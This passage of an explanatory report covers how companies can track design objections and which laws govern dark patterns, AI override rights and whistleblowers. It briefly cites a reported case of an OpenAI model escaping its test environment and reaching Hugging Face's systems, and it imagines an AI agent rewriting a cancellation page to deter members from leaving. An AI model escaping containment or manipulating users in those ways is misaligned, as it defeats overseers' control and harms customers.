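The release software must block planted faults from reaching customers, and staff should know that the company uses them. The company should report results for the team, not for individuals, or designers will see the test as a trap. Planted faults can't show whether people would object to a page that a manager wants, because no manager is defending the faults.

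How quickly managers answer objections shows whether they take them seriously. The company should measure the time from each objection to the written decision and include objections that are still open. If it leaves those out, a manager who answers nine objections in a day and ignores the tenth for a year would seem to answer everything promptly. Amazon's staff raised the problem of accidental Prime sign-ups in 2016, and the company didn't commit to lasting changes until 2021.

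The share of objections that reviewers uphold is harder to interpret. If it is close to zero, the reviews may be for show, or the guidelines may be unclear. If it is close to 100%, people may be raising only cases they are sure to win. A change in the share is a reason to read some of the records. The company should also check after a few months that each fix is still in place. Amazon, for example, released a clearer sign-up page and withdrew it about three months later.

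To learn whether objecting is safe, a company could compare objectors' promotions, pay rises, project assignments and departures over two years with those of colleagues at the same level. The numbers will be small, and objectors may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the comparison can't prove retaliation. But if four of the six people who put a release on hold last year have left, someone should ask them why. An analyst outside the objectors' line of management should keep the list of names.

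These figures omit cases where someone noticed a problem and said nothing. An anonymous survey could ask designers whether they have held back an objection in the past six months, and why. A team with no recorded objections but many held back needs attention more urgently than one with many recorded disputes.

An outside audit can test whether the records are true. Brandes cites a proof that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. Auditors therefore need the release software's list of everything that shipped, so they can look for pages without a record. They should also interview objectors privately and try to cancel a membership themselves. They shouldn't announce the date of the audit, since employees have altered their data for an audit and then changed it back.

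## What does the law require, and which objectors does it protect?

The law gives few designers a right to override an AI tool, but it often forbids the design they object to. The European Union (EU) requires that people be able to override AI systems only if it classes those systems as high-risk, and most design tools are not. Consumer law covers a deceptive screen whether a person or an AI model made it. The newest AI whistleblower laws protect only a small group of safety staff. A designer who objects to the pause-only page would have to rely on older, more general laws, which mainly protect people who report lawbreaking.

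Few if any courts have applied these laws to an AI-generated screen, so how they would treat the pause-only page is partly a guess.

### The European right to override an AI system

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on high-risk ones. Article 14 sets out what the provider, the company that builds such a system, must make possible for the people who oversee it. Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

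In the amended text that appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
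- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since how readily people defer to a system seems to depend partly on how much work it takes to disagree. The right to override is much stronger. It applies "in any particular situation", so an overseer can reject one result without showing that the system is generally faulty.

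Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. Amazon's designers lacked that authority. But the article doesn't specify how much authority is enough, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A company could name an overseer who may formally reject any output but whose boss complains about each rejection. Neither article protects the overseer from this pressure.

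Article 26 also requires something close to a hold when a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Deployers of high-risk systems must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

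### Why most design tools fall outside it

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists eight areas in which the Act treats stand-alone AI systems as high-risk, and design is not among them. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The other high-risk group is AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses, and describes most AI systems as posing limited or no risk. A tool that draws cancellation pages is almost certainly in that majority.

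Designers can still work on products that these articles cover. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its AI design tool draws the recruiter's screen with a ranked list and a "Proceed" button but no way to reject the ranking. The ranking software is high-risk, so Article 14 requires an interface through which people can oversee it effectively. A designer who notices the omission can cite that requirement, even though the Act doesn't impose it on the design tool.

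The high-risk list also includes AI for managing workers. An employer that used AI to score designers on how fast they work would probably be covered, and would have to tell the designers and their representatives about the system before using it.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted a postponement on 29 June. According to Pala (2026), lawmakers rushed it because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. So the designer of the recruiter's screen can cite Article 14 as a coming requirement but cannot yet accuse the company of breaking it.

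Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay does not change those demands. For designers, the main effect is another 16 months without the one law that puts a right to override in writing.

Another part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The finished pause-only page isn't an AI system, and a few unwanted payments of $15 would probably not count as significant harm. An agent that kept rewriting the live page until fewer members managed to leave would come closer to breaking the ban, though the harm might still be too small.

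Since August 2026, providers of generative tools have also had to mark synthetic images, text and other content as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Providers with tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The marks may help a company trace an image in its own designs, but they are unrelated to whether the design treats people fairly.

### Laws that cover the page whoever made it

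Consumer law is more useful to the designer because it depends mainly on how a screen affects customers. A company cannot avoid liability by explaining that the AI left out the button, since these laws generally don't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. The table shows the main rules in Europe, the United States and California.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 (EU) | Online platforms, except small companies | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or seriously impairs their free choice |
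| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Businesses selling to consumers | No misleading or aggressive practices; heavy barriers to ending a contract count against the business |
| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices |
| Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, or ROSCA (US) | Businesses selling automatically renewing subscriptions online | Clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges |
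| Automatic Renewal Law (California) | Businesses selling such subscriptions to Californians | Anyone who joined online can cancel online, without steps that obstruct or delay them |
| Consumer Privacy Act (California) | Larger businesses that handle Californians' personal data | Agreement that a business gets through a dark pattern is not consent |

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is the best-known European ban on deceptive design. It lists making a service harder to leave than to join among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidance. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because it found the site's paid blue checkmarks deceptive under this article. But the article applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and show it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces.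 A company that sells only its own membership usually isn't one. Article 25 also excludes practices that the older directive on unfair commercial practices covers, including most of what a shop does to its customers.

So a European designer should generally cite the older directive. It applies to nearly every business that sells to consumers, and authorities judging whether a practice is aggressive must consider any onerous barrier to ending a contract. Requiring a phone call to cancel a membership that took two clicks to join looks like such a barrier. Germany has had a simpler rule since July 2022, which requires businesses that sell subscriptions online to provide a cancellation button.

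In the United States, the FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A small loss to many people can count as substantial harm. The company would reply that members could avoid the harm by phoning. Amazon made roughly the same argument about its other ways to cancel.

ROSCA is more specific, but Congress did not define a "simple" way to stop the charges. In 2024 the FTC tried to settle the question with a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make leaving at least as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. Without the rule, the company and the FTC could argue for years over whether a phone line is simple enough, as Amazon and the FTC did over Iliad.

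California's subscription law is much clearer. Since July 2025, a business there may answer a cancellation request with a retention offer only if it shows a prominent, direct way to cancel at the same time. Showing only a pause button is almost exactly what that rule forbids. If the company has members in California, the designer's objection is based on a statute as well as a company guideline, and the product manager's reply that the page is only a test doesn't answer it.

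California's privacy law has the most useful definition of a dark pattern. An interface qualifies if it substantially impairs people's choices, and under the regulations the business's intent is not decisive. The law covers choices about personal data, so it would probably not apply to the pause-only page, but it would apply to a form that uses a pre-ticked box to get permission to sell someone's data. According to The Legal 500's *The Privacy Bills That Are Becoming Law In California* (2026), a separate California law, AB 2246, will from January 2027 require online services that under-18s are likely to use to take steps against specified harms, including by prohibiting dark patterns. Courts partly blocked the earlier law it replaces, and opponents may challenge this one too.

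The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could eventually give Europe a clearer rule. It is meant to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, across all businesses that sell to consumers. The Commission consulted the public about it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A designer objecting to a page this year can't use it, because a proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. That often takes two years or more, and companies then usually get time to adapt.

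### The new AI whistleblower laws

A law that prohibits a page design does not necessarily protect the person who points out the violation. Neither the FTC Act nor ROSCA contains its own protection against retaliation. Lawmakers have been writing new protections for people who work on AI, but to address much larger dangers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the most powerful AI models. It protects employees of those companies whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they report breaches of SB 53 or dangers that meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law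 Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

The designer of the cancellation page fails every part of this test. The membership company does not train frontier models, the designer is not a safety specialist, and unwanted subscriptions do not cause deaths. Even a designer at a leading AI laboratory would usually fail it, because designing screens is not safety work in this sense.

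The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or "AI violations". It had not passed by November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, and he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

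Sayidali and colleagues praise it mainly because people could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without showing that anyone broke a law. Their example is an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had warned the government of that risk beforehand might have had no protection.

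The pause-only page poses a different kind of danger, because it could cost members money. The designer's better argument would be that the page is an "AI violation", a term that includes breaches of federal law related to the development or use of AI. But ROSCA is about subscriptions, and a court might well decide that using an AI tool to draw the page does not turn a breach of ROSCA into an AI violation. It is also unclear whether the bill would apply to the membership company. The Legal 500 describes it as covering people at AI companies, while the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley says it covers those who develop and deploy AI.

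New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the laws her office could use, including the state's RAISE Act, which from January 2027 will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents. The briefing describes no new right for people who lose their jobs after using the portal. A designer could send the cancellation page to the attorney general, whose office also enforces New York's consumer law, but the AI portal was not set up for complaints like that.

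California's AB 2021, sponsored by the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), was the proposal closest to a designer's daily work. According to the National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026), whistleblowers could have received 15% to 33% of the resulting fines or settlements, and employees who suffered retaliation could have sued for twice their lost pay. Mondaq's *California Proposes Financial Incentive For Data Privacy Violation Whistleblowers* notes that the bill would also have protected an employee's "other efforts to stop" a breach of the privacy law. That phrase might have covered a designer who refused to ship a deceptive consent form, even one who never contacted a regulator. AB 2021 probably failed, since it does not appear in The Legal 500's November list of the session's main privacy bills that became law. Even if enacted, it would not have covered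 the cancellation page.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches at work, to breaches of the Act. The Commission's AI Office has an online tool for reports. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within 14 whether it can handle the case, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. But the pause-only page probably breaks no rule in the AI Act, so the office would have nothing to investigate.

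### Why older laws may help more

The same EU directive protects people who report breaches of consumer law, including the rules on unfair commercial practices. A European designer who reports the pause-only page as a breach of consumer law therefore has a much better claim than one who reports it as an AI problem. The designer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, but doesn't have to be right about the law. If the designer suffers harm at work after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

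However, a remark in a design review may not count as a report. Under the directive, people report through the company's internal channel, which most companies with 50 or more workers must have, or to an authority, so a designer who has only asked "Where is the cancel button?" has probably done neither.

In the United States, an objector's protection depends heavily on state law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state whistleblower laws protect only people who report that someone has broken a law. New York's also protects people who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

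California's general whistleblower law suits the designer well. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking a law and tells a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The harm need not be catastrophic, the employer need not be an AI company, and the employee need not complain to the government. A designer who tells the head of product that the page's missing button breaks the state's subscription law would probably be protected, but probably not if she says only that it breaks the company's own guideline.

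A designer who places a hold could make that difference with one line of text that names the law beside the guideline, or asks the company's lawyers which law applies. However, a product manager who reads "this is illegal" may become more defensive than one who reads "this breaks our guideline", and companies tend to move legal questions into private conversations. Citing a law also doesn't help with designs that are unfair but lawful. If an AI assistant tells departing members that it will miss them, a designer may reasonably call that manipulative but have no statute to cite.

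### The dismissal of an OpenAI executive

Legal protection is also hard to use, because the employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic conversation for verified adults. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had announced the plan in October 2025 for release in early 2026. OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

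*OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a male colleague had accused the executive of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ..." (quoted by Landymore in Futurism). It also acknowledged that she had made valuable contributions.

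A council that advises OpenAI on well-being shared her view and had asked the company to reconsider the launch. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety, and that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

The public facts are consistent with either account, because an executive who opposes a launch can also mistreat a colleague. To decide between them, an outsider would want to know when the complaint arrived, whether the people who judged it knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated others who faced similar accusations. OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence.

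A court might never consider motive. California's general whistleblower law might not cover her warnings unless they concerned something unlawful, and adult mode would have been legal in many places. SB 53 would not cover them either, because erotica falls far short of its threshold of catastrophic risk.

Similar disputes have followed. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers argued the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. A former engineer at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, alleges in a California lawsuit that the company fired him for repeatedly warning about safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety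 Warnings*. Designers might also raise concerns about bias, so a ruling in that case could matter to them.

Contracts can also keep people quiet after they leave a company. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but a designer who leaves an ordinary company over a cancellation page can't count on the same attention.

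A company that wants designers to object can protect them more than the law requires. It could extend its ban on retaliation to anyone who objects in good faith under its own guidelines, and exclude ethical objections from its severance agreements. It could also have someone outside the line of management review any dismissal, demotion or poor rating of a person who has placed a hold in the past year. That reviewer would see the dates and comparable cases, which outsiders lack in the OpenAI dispute. The company could still act on a genuine complaint against a designer, and it would have better evidence of its reasons if the designer sued.
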